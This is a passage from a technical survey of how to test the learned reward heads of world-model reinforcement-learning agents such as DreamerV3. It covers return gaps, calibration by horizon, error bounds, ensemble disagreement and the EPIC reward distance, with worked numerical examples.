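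The algebra is the same for rewards. In the coin example, the correction lowers the perfect model's squared error from 0.32 to 0.16 and leaves the other model's at 0.20, so the perfect model now has the lower error. The remaining 0.16 is the environment's variance, which is the same for every model. *Perception into Imagination* uses a simpler precaution, averaging four imagined rollouts when it evaluates reward predictions.

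Running the policy separately in the model and the environment causes a similar problem, even when the environment is deterministic. A policy that chooses heads or tails at random can choose differently in each, so the rollouts can disagree even if the model is perfect. A deterministic trained actor will also choose different actions once the model's state differs from the real one. Both rollouts therefore have to use the same actions, and the experimenter must decide which rollout supplies them.

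If the actions come from the real rollout, the test may miss state-action pairs that the policy would reach only in the model. If they come from the imagined rollout, the test covers the states whose predicted rewards trained the actor, so it is better at finding false rewards that the actor has learned to pursue. But the actor would have responded to what it observed in the real environment, so the result applies to that sequence of actions and may differ from what the policy would earn there.

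## Predicted return against realised return in agents trained in imagination

A policy's realised return, J, is the sum of the rewards it collects when run in the real environment. Measuring it doesn't require resets or matched actions. The return gap is the predicted return minus the realised return, Ĵ − J, so it is positive when the model overestimates the return.

The chosen policy's gap was only one of the three parts of regret in the false-state example, so it doesn't determine regret on its own. A head that adds 5 to every reward produces a gap of 50 at γ = 0.9 but causes no regret. A head that misses sparse rewards can produce almost no gap, because the policy doesn't pursue those rewards and so doesn't earn them. The DreamerV3 agent that got stuck after the first of three jobs may have predicted its own poor return quite accurately.

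### What goes into a predicted return

With the critic's estimate of later rewards included, an agent's predicted return from a starting state is

Ĵ = Σₜ γᵗ pₜ r̂ₜ + γʰ pₕ V, for t = 0 to h − 1

Here h is the number of imagined steps, r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t, V is the critic's estimate for the last imagined state, and pₜ is the predicted probability that the episode is still running at step t.

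In an endless task with the same reward at every step, the critic would supply about 95% of DreamerV3's predicted return, because 0.997¹⁶ ≈ 0.95. A test of the reward head should therefore leave out the critic's value estimate, V, and compare predicted with real rewards over the same h steps.

Leaving out pₜ can also create a gap between predicted and realised return. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes an agent whose episodes lasted about 10 steps but whose imagined rollouts lasted 15. The world model recognised endings well, and 99.7% of the rollouts ended within 15 steps. A naive score that ignored these endings still included later rewards and a critic estimate, both based on latent states the model had never trained on. If every step gave a reward of 1, that score before discounting would be 15 plus the critic's estimate, instead of 10.

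Predicted and realised returns can match even when the individual reward predictions are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, give the true and predicted rewards for a single rollout, chosen as an illustration, that moves away from states the world model has learned well. In the first imagined frame they show, the two rewards differ by 0.12. In the second they differ by 0.19 in the opposite direction, so a test that compared totals after two frames would have found a gap of only 0.06. By the seventh frame the rewards differ by 1.30, and the totals for all seven differ by 4.27. Adding up absolute differences, as the hallucinated reward error does, prevents this cancellation.

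### Calibration by horizon

One can learn more by checking whether predictions of a given size are right on average, separately for each number of imagined steps. A model's reward predictions are calibrated at k steps if, whenever it predicts a reward of x for k steps ahead, the environment gives x on average. The test has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record the observations and rewards.
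2. From many points along the run, let the model and the actor imagine the next h steps.
3. For each k up to h, group the predictions for step k by size.
4. In each group, compare the average prediction with the average reward the environment gave k steps later. Repeat this with the total reward over the first k steps.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the test produces these results for 1,000 predictions at each horizon:

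| Predicted reward | Predictions | Average real reward, 1 step ahead | Average real reward, 15 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| All (average 0.26) | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The average gap is zero at both horizons, but at 15 steps the high predictions are far too high and the low ones are too low. A planner that chose only among the 200 highest predictions would predict a reward of 0.9 and get 0.5.

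Calibration alone doesn't make a reward head useful. A head that always predicts 0.26 is perfectly calibrated here but gives the policy nothing to optimise, so the test should also report how much the predictions vary.

If the world model is stochastic, each predicted return should be an average over several imagined rollouts from the same starting point. As with the hallucinated reward error, using single rollouts would make even a perfect model appear inaccurate.

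### A bound with separate terms for reward and dynamics

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a limit on the return gap that separates the reward head's errors from those of the dynamics. Their Lemma 1 is

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here ε_rew is the reward head's largest error for any state and action, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one. The other constants are Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change per unit of change in the input: L_f for the next state, L_r for the reward and L_π for the policy's action. The lemma assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the predicted return sums predicted rewards over an infinite horizon, without a critic.

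The proof compares the policy's rewards in the environment and in the model, starting from the same state. At each step, the rewards can differ because the imagined state is wrong or because the head predicts the wrong reward for that state. The head's error is at most ε_rew per step, so its discounted sum over all steps is at most ε_rew/(1 − γ).

The dynamics term is larger because errors can compound. If the real and imagined states are a distance d apart, the policy's actions differ by up to L_π·d, so states and actions together differ by up to (1 + L_π)d. The next states then differ by up to L_f(1 + L_π)d, plus a new error of up to ε_dyn. Each step therefore multiplies an old error by up to L_f(1 + L_π), while discounting multiplies its weight by γ. Summing over later steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)). The factor L_r(1 + L_π) converts a distance between states into a difference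 in reward. The numerator contains γ because both runs start in the same state, and the remaining factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because a new error can arise at every step.

The sum is finite only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, so that discounting outpaces the growth of errors. With γ = 0.9, L_f = L_π = 0.5 and L_r = 1, the coefficient of ε_rew is 10 and that of ε_dyn is about 42. Raising L_f to 0.7 increases the coefficient of ε_dyn to about 245, and the condition fails at L_f = 0.75.

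Many ordinary tasks don't meet this condition. If an object stays still until pushed, any error in its position persists, so L_f is at least 1. At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, L_π would then have to be below about 0.003, so the policy could barely respond to changes in the state. Sparse rewards are another problem, because a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a goal region has no finite L_r.

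In the false-state example, the dynamics are exact and ε_rew is 2, so the bound is 20. This equals the gap for a policy that stays in the false state. But the bound is also 20 for a policy that stays in a correctly predicted state, even though that policy's gap is 0.

Timor and colleagues measured this looseness in 525 test configurations, each with an environment, a policy and an imperfect model. Of these, 375 were control problems with quadratic rewards and 150 were synthetic environments with smooth dynamics and rewards. The bound held in every configuration, as it should when the lemma's assumptions are met. The median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 65 overall, 29 for the control problems and 286 for the synthetic environments. In the tightest case of each kind, the gap was about 99.9% of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 is not a reliable way to estimate the gap.

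Replacing the worst-case errors with average ones makes the bound smaller but removes the guarantee. In the false-state example, using the mean squared error of 0.004 in place of 2 would give a bound of 0.04, although the gap is 20. Timor and colleagues used held-out mean squared errors as practical substitutes when they studied how quickly each kind of error falls with more data. Their fitted curves imply that ten times as much data cuts the reward error by about 89% and the dynamics error by only 22%. They point out that a reward is a single number, while the next state has many dimensions. This suggests that dynamics will often be harder to learn than reward, but the environment was synthetic and no policy had optimised against the reward.

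### Noise and systematic bias

An agent can imagine many rollouts cheaply, which removes the effect of some reward errors but not others. Timor and colleagues analyse this for REINFORCE, a method that makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. Suppose every reward contains fresh random noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The estimated policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy, is still right on average. The noise adds at most

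σ²HW² / [K(1 − γ)²]

to the variance of the estimate. K is the number of rollouts, H is their length, and W² measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to changes in its weights. Doubling the number of rollouts halves this limit.

A head with a systematic bias instead adds the same error b(s, a) whenever the policy takes action a in state s. Let B be the expected discounted sum of these errors along the policy's path. The expected squared error of a gradient estimate averaged over K rollouts is its single-rollout variance divided by K, plus ‖∇B‖². More rollouts reduce only the first term.

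Suppose a policy goes to the false state with probability p and otherwise to a rewarding state. Its true return is 10(1 − p), which falls as p increases. The head's bias adds 20p, so the predicted return is 10 + 10p, which rises as p increases. Using more rollouts would make the estimated effect of p more precise but would not correct its direction.

A trained reward head's errors are nearly all systematic, even when they look random across states. The head gives the same prediction every time the policy reaches the same latent state, so repeated visits don't average its error away.

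### Tracing a gap to its cause

The proof of Lemma 1 uses the true reward of imagined states, which is usually unknown. A different comparison needs only recorded data and uses the reward head to score first the real trajectory, then the imagined one. The table gives an invented example with discounted totals over 15 steps.

| Rewards added up | Total | Change | What the change measures |
|---|---|---|---|
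| Real rewards | 6.0 | | |
| Head's predictions on latent states encoded from real observations | 6.5 | +0.5 | The head's error on real states |
| Head's predictions on states imagined with the same actions | 9.0 | +2.5 | The effect of replacing real states with imagined ones |
| Head's predictions on states imagined with the actor's own choices | 9.5 | +0.5 | The effect of different actions |

The critic estimates the return after step 15. If its discounted estimate is 8.0 and the policy then earns 5.0, the critic adds 3.0 to the gap, bringing the total to 6.5.

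The head is fairly accurate on real states here, and most of the gap over the first 15 steps appears when the model starts to imagine states. This doesn't show whether the dynamics or the head causes the gap. The model may have left out a crash or produced one in a form that the head doesn't recognise. Reading events directly from the imagined frames, as Liu and Tang did in Atari games, can help distinguish the two.

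The critic's error may also come from the reward head, because the critic learned from predicted rewards. Training a second critic on the same policy's real rewards would show how much of the first critic's error comes from the imagined rollouts.

One can also test the dynamics without using reward. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies to imitate either real demonstrations or a world model's rollouts of those demonstrations. On tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark, the policies that imitated the rollouts did far worse. Since imitation doesn't use reward, a faulty reward predictor can't explain the difference.

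*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes how faulty dynamics harmed a policy trained in a world model of a battle game with ten heroes. The model reproduced only 17% of real stuns, and its heroes died 2.4 times less often than in the real game. During training, the policy learned to stop fighting and won fewer real games. No measurement inside the world model tracked this decline, which showed up only when the policy was run in the real game.

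### Gaps and reward errors in trained agents

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for an agent that plans with a Dreamer world model. The planner starts with a few action sequences based on the policy's choices and adjusts them to raise their predicted return. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upright, they found the differences "quite small" across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that short imagined rollouts and frequent replanning kept the policy from exploiting the model.

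The result is encouraging but covers only one task, and the paper notes that models of other environments may be less accurate. The agent's average return was 147 out of a possible 1,000, so it probably spent little time in high-reward states. The small gap between predicted and realised return therefore doesn't show how accurate the predictions would be for a policy that kept the pendulum upright.

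Reward predictions can also serve as a monitor after training. In Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, a trained DreamerV3 agent imagines 16 steps ahead at every real step. Once those steps have passed, the monitor calculates

e = (1/16) Σᵢ |r̂ₜ₊ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ|, for i = 1 to 16

This check needs no resets or extra runs, but the environment must keep supplying rewards. In a simulated walking task, the error was negligible until Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50%, then rose clearly as the walker kept falling. It also rose sharply when they tripled the gear ratio of the elbow in a simulated robot arm.

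The monitor worked less well on a quadcopter flying around the corners of a square. The reward error rose only slightly when a sudden force struck the simulated quadcopter, and it fell slightly when the experimenters hit the real one with a broomstick. The error in predicted observations peaked both times. The reward function gave small rewards for approaching a corner and large ones for passing it, so the effect of a blow depended on where the quadcopter was.

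A low reward error therefore doesn't show that the model still fits the environment, and the error can be high even when the head still tracks reward. Changing gravity, for example, alters the walker's movements, but the head may still give the correct reward for each state it receives. Comparing the head's predictions on the real states with the environment's rewards would check this. Domberg and Schildbach illustrate the monitor with individual runs and give no false-alarm rates, so its reliability is hard to judge.

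### When a world model puts policies in the wrong order

A gap between predicted and realised return becomes harmful when it makes the agent prefer a worse policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls two models of the dynamics exploitable if one gives policy A a higher return than policy B and the other gives B a higher return than A. It proves that two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This holds for any set of policies that contains an open region, roughly meaning that the agent can adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction.

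The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, the two models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If no policy has such a change, the models rank all policies in the same order.

The result concerns dynamics, with a fixed reward and finitely many states and actions. The theorem also covers two rewards with the same dynamics, so an imperfect reward head will misorder some policies too, unless its errors are as harmless as adding a constant.

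These reversals can be too small to matter, so the paper also limits their size. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next states. No two policies can be in opposite orders by more than ε in both models if 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, is at most

H = ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The paper calls H the safe horizon. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, it is 11, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. DreamerV3's effective horizon is about 333. With the same δ, the formula limits reversals only to about 256, when the highest possible return is 333. Like ε_dyn, δ is a worst case, so a deterministic model that gets a single transition wrong has δ = 1 and a safe horizon of only 1 + ε.

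The guarantee is much stronger when the dynamics are exact and only the reward head has errors. Every policy's predicted return is within ε_rew/(1 − γ) of its true return, so if the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, the predicted and true gaps between them can't both exceed that limit. With ε_rew = 0.01, the limit at DreamerV3's discount is about 3.3. But a single false reward of 1 raises ε_rew to 1 and the limit to 333, which is too large to be useful.

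### Disagreement among several reward heads

When no real rewards are available to measure the gap, a common substitute is to train several reward heads on the same data from different initial weights and check where their predictions disagree. This assumes that the heads agree where they have plenty of data and extrapolate differently elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues use this idea to filter imagined rollouts, but their five small networks predict the encoding of the next observation instead of the reward. The networks disagreed more as rollouts got longer, so the filter compares the disagreement at each state with the average for the same imagined step. It flags a state if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above that average, and discards a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged.

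In the driving simulator CARLA, an agent with this filter and a bonus for exploring uncertain states earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3. The filter alone also helped. These results don't show whether the discarded rollouts had larger reward errors. The filter's averages also adapt to recent rollouts, so it could miss a policy whose rollouts all move into unfamiliar states at once.

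Disagreement detects only part of the heads' error. For K heads with average prediction r̄,

(1/K) Σₖ (r̂ₖ − r)² = (r̄ − r)² + (1/K) Σₖ (r̂ₖ − r̄)²

The last term is the disagreement, and (r̄ − r)² is the squared error the heads share. Suppose five heads predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 in the false state, where the true reward is 0. The disagreement is 0.004 and the shared squared error is 4, so the low disagreement makes the predictions look reliable even though they are badly wrong.

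Whether disagreement reveals a fault depends on why the heads are wrong. Ordinary preference learning failed in 24% of runs on Chen and colleagues' lava task. If each of five heads independently had a 24% chance of learning the wrong rule, there would be about a 75% chance that only some would learn it and therefore disagree with the others. The chance that all five would be wrong is less than 0.1%. In the spoon example, however, all five could easily learn the same wrong rule from positions in front of the face, and would then agree on a false reward behind the person's head.

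Heads in the same agent usually share an encoder and a world model. If the latent state leaves out the food on the spoon, or the dynamics fail to predict a crash, every head receives the same faulty input. Separate encoders and world models would make the heads' errors less similar, but they would take more compute to train and would still learn from the same data.

Some agents subtract a penalty for disagreement from the predicted return. This discourages the policy from entering uncertain states, but not from pursuing a false reward on which all the heads agree. It can also keep the agent away from good states. Spieler and Behnke took a trained TD-MPC2, another planning agent, and added a penalty for disagreement among its value estimates. Its average return on eight simulated humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166, almost entirely because the return on one reaching task fell from 5,037 to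 399.

Disagreement is more useful for deciding where to collect real rewards. Some of those rewards should still come from states with high predicted reward and little disagreement, because a shared overestimate would occur there.

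## The EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one

The return gap counts harmless errors, such as a constant added to every reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance that ignores such errors, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It compares two reward functions without training a policy on either. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 whenever the two rewards differ only by a positive scale factor and potential shaping.

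### Why potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In a maze, the potential might rise towards the exit, so the agent gets a bonus for approaching the exit and pays for moving away.

Most of these bonuses and charges cancel over a trajectory. For three steps, the discounted sum is

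[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

After T steps, the discounted sum of the shaping terms is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first term shrinks to 0 as T grows, as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also notes, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

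Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case in which every state has the potential c/(γ − 1). For c = 5 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −50, which accounts for the return gap of 50.

Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that adding any term other than potential shaping changes the best policies for some reward and some dynamics.

### The canonical form and the Pearson distance

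Two rewards that differ only by shaping can look very different from one transition to the next. EPIC therefore converts each reward to a canonical form before comparing them:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are independent random draws from one distribution of states, and A is a random draw from a distribution of actions. The term E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving s. Shaping with a high Φ(s) lowers every reward for leaving s, and therefore this average, so subtracting the average undoes the change. The term with γR(s′, A, S′) does the same for the potential of s′, and the last term removes any constant.

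EPIC then draws transitions from a coverage distribution and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The Pearson distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying either reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because it doesn't change the correlation.

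Suppose an environment has two states, 0 and 1, and one action. The discount is 0.5, and arriving in state 1 gives a reward of 1. A shaped version of this reward uses potentials of 0 for state 0 and 2 for state 1, and all four transitions are equally likely.

| Transition | Reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Canonical form of either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
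| 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 → 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The original and shaped rewards have a mean squared difference of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.71, so their Pearson distance before canonicalisation is 0.38. The shaped reward averages 1 for leaving state 0, −1 for leaving state 1, and 0 overall. Its canonical value for the transition from 0 to 1 is therefore 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The original reward has the same canonical value for this transition, and the canonical values for the other three transitions also match, so the EPIC distance is 0.

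EPIC is a pseudometric, so different rewards can have a distance of 0. The distance is the same in both directions, and the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This helps when true rewards are hard to obtain. If an early checkpoint of a reward head was within 0.03 of the true reward and the current head is within 0.02 of that checkpoint, the current head is within 0.05 of the true reward. All three distances have to use the same coverage and sampling distributions, so the bound doesn't cover states that only the newer policy reaches.

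### EPIC against two other distances

Gleave and colleagues built two alternatives to compare with EPIC. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the two rewards' returns over whole episodes. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) uses gradient descent to search all rescaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other reward.

They first tested the distances on hand-written rewards in PointMass, where the agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle. One reward gives 1 close to the middle, and another is a shaped version of it. EPIC gave this equivalent pair a distance below 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC 0.56.

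NPEC's error came from its search, which didn't find the best match. ERC failed because the agent started in a random state. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from an episode's return, so with random starts it changes returns by different amounts and weakens the correlation.

EPIC was also faster than NPEC. A quick version made all 25 comparisons between five PointMass rewards in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide. NPEC took over eight hours and had intervals up to 0.32 wide. Training three policies on each reward would have taken about four hours.

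EPIC is fast, but it needs rewards that some environments can't supply. It averages over random draws for every transition it tests, so the quick version needed about 17 million rewards and the full version about a billion, most of them for transitions that the agent never made. A reward written as a program can be computed for these transitions, but an environment that gives rewards only as the agent acts has no way to provide them.

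Because EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, it can also separate rewards that lead to the same behaviour. In one small grid, two rewards had the same best policy when every move succeeded, but EPIC put them 0.27 apart. If the agent could slip, only one of them made a detour away from a cliff worthwhile. Detecting such differences is useful if the reward will be reused in another environment, but it can penalise a reward head that is good enough for its own.

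### Learned rewards in a maze with a moved wall

The main test used PointMaze, in which the agent moves around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards in the training maze. One came from regression on the true reward, the method closest to how a reward head learns, and one came from preferences. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. The researchers also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, to make the distances misleading. It is identical to the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal.

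"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" measures each reward's distance from the true reward on rollouts of a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture that switches between the two. It then trains new policies on each reward, both in the training maze and in one with the wall moved. Policies trained in the first maze run into the wall when they are used in the second.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | True return, training maze | True return, changed maze |
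|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, a low EPIC distance in the training maze was associated with a good return in both mazes. Their order by distance was the same under all three coverage distributions, and each one's distance varied by less than a factor of two.

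The other two distances were less stable. Under random coverage, the state-only AIRL reward's NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times the preference reward's, but under expert coverage it was only about twice as large. For ERC, the ratios were 22 and 1.5. Some NPEC estimates also exceeded 1, although the exact distance can't be greater than 1.

These results show that EPIC separates good rewards from bad ones, but not that it can rank the good ones. The preference reward was about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward, yet it led to better policies in the changed maze, better even than those trained on the true reward. Four learned rewards in one simple maze are also a small sample. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states, and found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC and regret. Distances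 that use the environment's dynamics correlated somewhat more strongly with regret. But random rewards differ everywhere, whereas a trained reward head may be wrong in only a few states.

Mirage is that kind of reward. Under random and expert coverage, it looked closer to the true reward than any learned reward, but policies trained on it were among the worst. The random policy rarely reached the false state, and the expert was even less likely to. The problem showed up under the mixture because the expert's actions took the agent around the wall and the random ones then took it away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues warn that any test that treats a reward as a black box can only judge it on the transitions the test visits.

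Mirage's wide confidence interval under random coverage was a warning sign. It ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the learned rewards were within 1% of their averages. A wide interval can mean that a few rare samples determine the distance. But under expert coverage, Mirage's whole interval was below 0.0001, so a narrow interval near zero is not reassuring.

Gleave and colleagues also deliberately tested unsuitable coverage. When they confined a random policy to a tiny square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.71, above the 0.56 of the worse AIRL reward in the normal maze rankings. With rollouts that went to the corner opposite the goal, the two AIRL rewards swapped places in the ranking. Mirage's distance was at most 0.00005 in both cases.

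### The regret bound and its constant K

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough EPIC distance guarantees a small regret. Let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one. In an environment with finitely many states and actions,

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ is the square root of the average squared true reward under the coverage distribution. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the best policy for R and the best policy for R̂. If either policy makes some transition with probability p at some time step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition probability q, then K must be at least p/q. If q is 0, no K is large enough and the guarantee no longer applies.

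The proof goes through these steps:

1. Scale both canonical rewards so that their average square is 1. EPIC is then half of their root-mean-square difference, so their average absolute difference is at most 2D.
2. A policy visits any transition at most K times as often as the coverage distribution does. Its average error per step is therefore at most 2KD, and its return under the two scaled rewards differs by at most 2KD/(1 − γ).
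3. Regret compares two policies, which doubles this to 4KD/(1 − γ).
4. Undoing the scaling multiplies the result by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most 4‖R‖₂. This gives the factor of 16.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the first step works only if the coverage distribution is the one EPIC uses for its random draws. EPIC draws s and s′ independently, so the strict guarantee needs coverage of every pair of states, even pairs with no possible transition between them. If that coverage is uniform, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions.

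They also object to ‖R‖₂. Adding 1,000 to every reward changes neither the regret nor the EPIC distance, but in the 1,000-state example it would make the bound about 3,000 times larger. They argue for judging regret against the difference between the best and worst available returns, and prove that EPIC gives no guarantee of that form.

A large distance also doesn't guarantee a large regret. If every action leads to the same random next state, all policies earn the same return and the regret is 0 whatever the rewards are. Gleave and colleagues therefore note that no reward distance can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment.

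An agent's latent states usually vary continuously, so the finite version doesn't apply to them directly. The continuous version adds a term for the distance between the policies' transitions and those in the coverage distribution. Like the bound on the return gap, it assumes a limit on how quickly rewards change, so sparse rewards are again a problem.

### EPIC on the one false state in a thousand

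In the 1,000-state example, the true and predicted rewards have a correlation of 0.978 when all states are equally likely. The EPIC distance is therefore √(0.0216/2), or about 0.10, although the policy loses its entire return.

The bound is too loose to predict this loss. The policy stays in the false state, which makes up a thousandth of the coverage distribution, so K is at least 1,000. With ‖R‖₂ = 0.316 and γ = 0.9, the bound on regret is about 5,300, while the agent can lose at most 10. For the bound to guarantee a regret below 10, the distance would have to be below about 0.0002. If the coverage distribution pairs states independently, K is at least a million.

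A larger environment makes the mismatch worse. With one false state in a million and the same share of rewarding states, the distance falls to about 0.003 but the bound rises to about 170,000. The distance shrinks with the square root of the false state's frequency, while K grows in inverse proportion to that frequency.

EPIC can also rank two heads in the wrong order. If the false state is removed and every prediction has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1, the noise is again too small to cause regret. But the correlation is 0.949 and the distance is 0.16, which is larger than the distance of about 0.10 for the head that ruins the policy. The direction of an error also has almost no effect on the distance. Predicting −2 in the false state instead of 2 leaves the distance at about 0.10 but reduces the regret to 0.

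The EPIC distance can also be undefined when the policy's own visits are used as coverage. An agent that stays in the false state always receives 0 and predicts 2. Both rewards are constant, so their correlation is 0/0, but the absolute error is still 2.

The distance depends heavily on how the visits are distributed:

| Where the states come from | EPIC distance | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
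| All 1,000 states equally | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Half as above, half in the false state | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 10% in the false state, 90% in rewarding states | 1 | 0.2 |
| The false state only | Undefined | 2 |

In the third row, the head predicts 2 where the reward is 0 and 1 where the reward is 1, so the predicted and true rewards are perfectly negatively correlated on those visits.

A good policy can produce a misleadingly high distance. Suppose it visits only states with rewards close to 1, which vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the head's predictions have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation is then about 0.10 and the distance is 0.67, nearly the value for unrelated rewards, even though the predictions are off by less than 0.1 on average. As a policy improves, its rewards may vary less, which makes the correlation more sensitive to noise. Reporting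 the absolute error and the spread of true rewards alongside EPIC makes this easy to recognise.

### A head that reads only the state

The reward heads in Dreamer agents read one latent state and predict the reward for arriving there. EPIC is much simpler for such a head. The derivation below is from EPIC's definition and is not a result from Gleave and colleagues' paper.

Let the reward for a transition be g(s′), a function of the state the agent arrives in. Every average in the canonical form is then an average of g over the same distribution of states. Call it m. The canonical form becomes

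C(R)(s, a, s′) = g(s′) + γm − m − γm = g(s′) − m

This is the reward of the next state minus a constant. If the reward instead belongs to the state the agent leaves, so that R(s, a, s′) = g(s), the result is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γg(s′) − g(s) − γm = γ[g(s′) − m]

The only difference is the factor γ, and neither that factor nor the constant affects the correlation. When the true reward also depends only on the state, EPIC is therefore the plain Pearson distance between predicted and true rewards over the next states in the coverage distribution, and computing it requires no random draws. The two-state example canonicalised the unshaped reward this way, by subtracting 0.5.

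EPIC adds very little to a correlation coefficient for heads that depend only on the arrival state. Two rewards that each depend only on that state can differ through shaping only by a constant, because any other shaping term also depends on the state the agent left. EPIC's main advantage over correlation, ignoring shaping, matters only for a head that reads more than one state or whose latent state carries enough memory to reproduce a shaping term. SLOPE's head, which learns reward plus a shaping term, may be such a head.

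The two forms of the derivation also show that a one-step delay doesn't affect EPIC distance. A head that outputs g(s) when the agent leaves a state has a distance of 0 from a reward that gives g(s′) when the agent arrives, because the delayed reward equals γ times the immediate one plus a shaping term with potential −g. The delay is harmless in an endless task, but mean squared error and recall at the exact reward step would both penalize it.

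Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider reward distances particularly suitable for offline tests when the dataset contains true rewards. The derivation supports this for heads that take only the state as input, because a replay buffer contains every reward the calculation needs. For other heads, the canonical form also requires the true rewards of transitions that aren't in the buffer.

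### Encoded, sampled and mismatched latent states

EPIC needs a distribution of states, which for a reward head are latent states. The simplest choice is to encode recorded observations and pair each latent state with the reward the environment gave. This uses real observations with known true rewards, but it covers only states that earlier policies visited. The encoder also changes during training, so the recorded sequences have to be encoded again with each checkpoint's encoder. Latent states saved from an older encoder would produce errors unrelated to the head's current use.

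If the latent state leaves out something that determines reward, such as the food on the spoon, two moments with different rewards can have the same latent state. The head must then give both the same prediction, which lowers the correlation. The lower correlation is correct because the agent can't recover the missing information either.

The latent states can instead come from imagined rollouts, where the agent uses the reward head. Each state then needs a true reward from a parallel real rollout with the same actions, as for the hallucinated reward error. EPIC changes only the comparison between the two lists of rewards.

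Drawing random vectors as latent states would be much easier, but most of them may be unlike anything the encoder produces, which can make the distances misleading. When Gleave and colleagues drew the components of each PointMaze state from a normal distribution, the sound regression reward's distance from the true reward rose from 0.036 to 0.40 because of errors in irrelevant states. The distance for Mirage, a false reward, fell to 0.00006, making it look almost equivalent to the true reward.

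For heads that read an action as well as a latent state, the canonical form needs predictions for other actions in the same state. Let g(s, a) be the reward and ḡ(s) its average over actions. By the same derivation,

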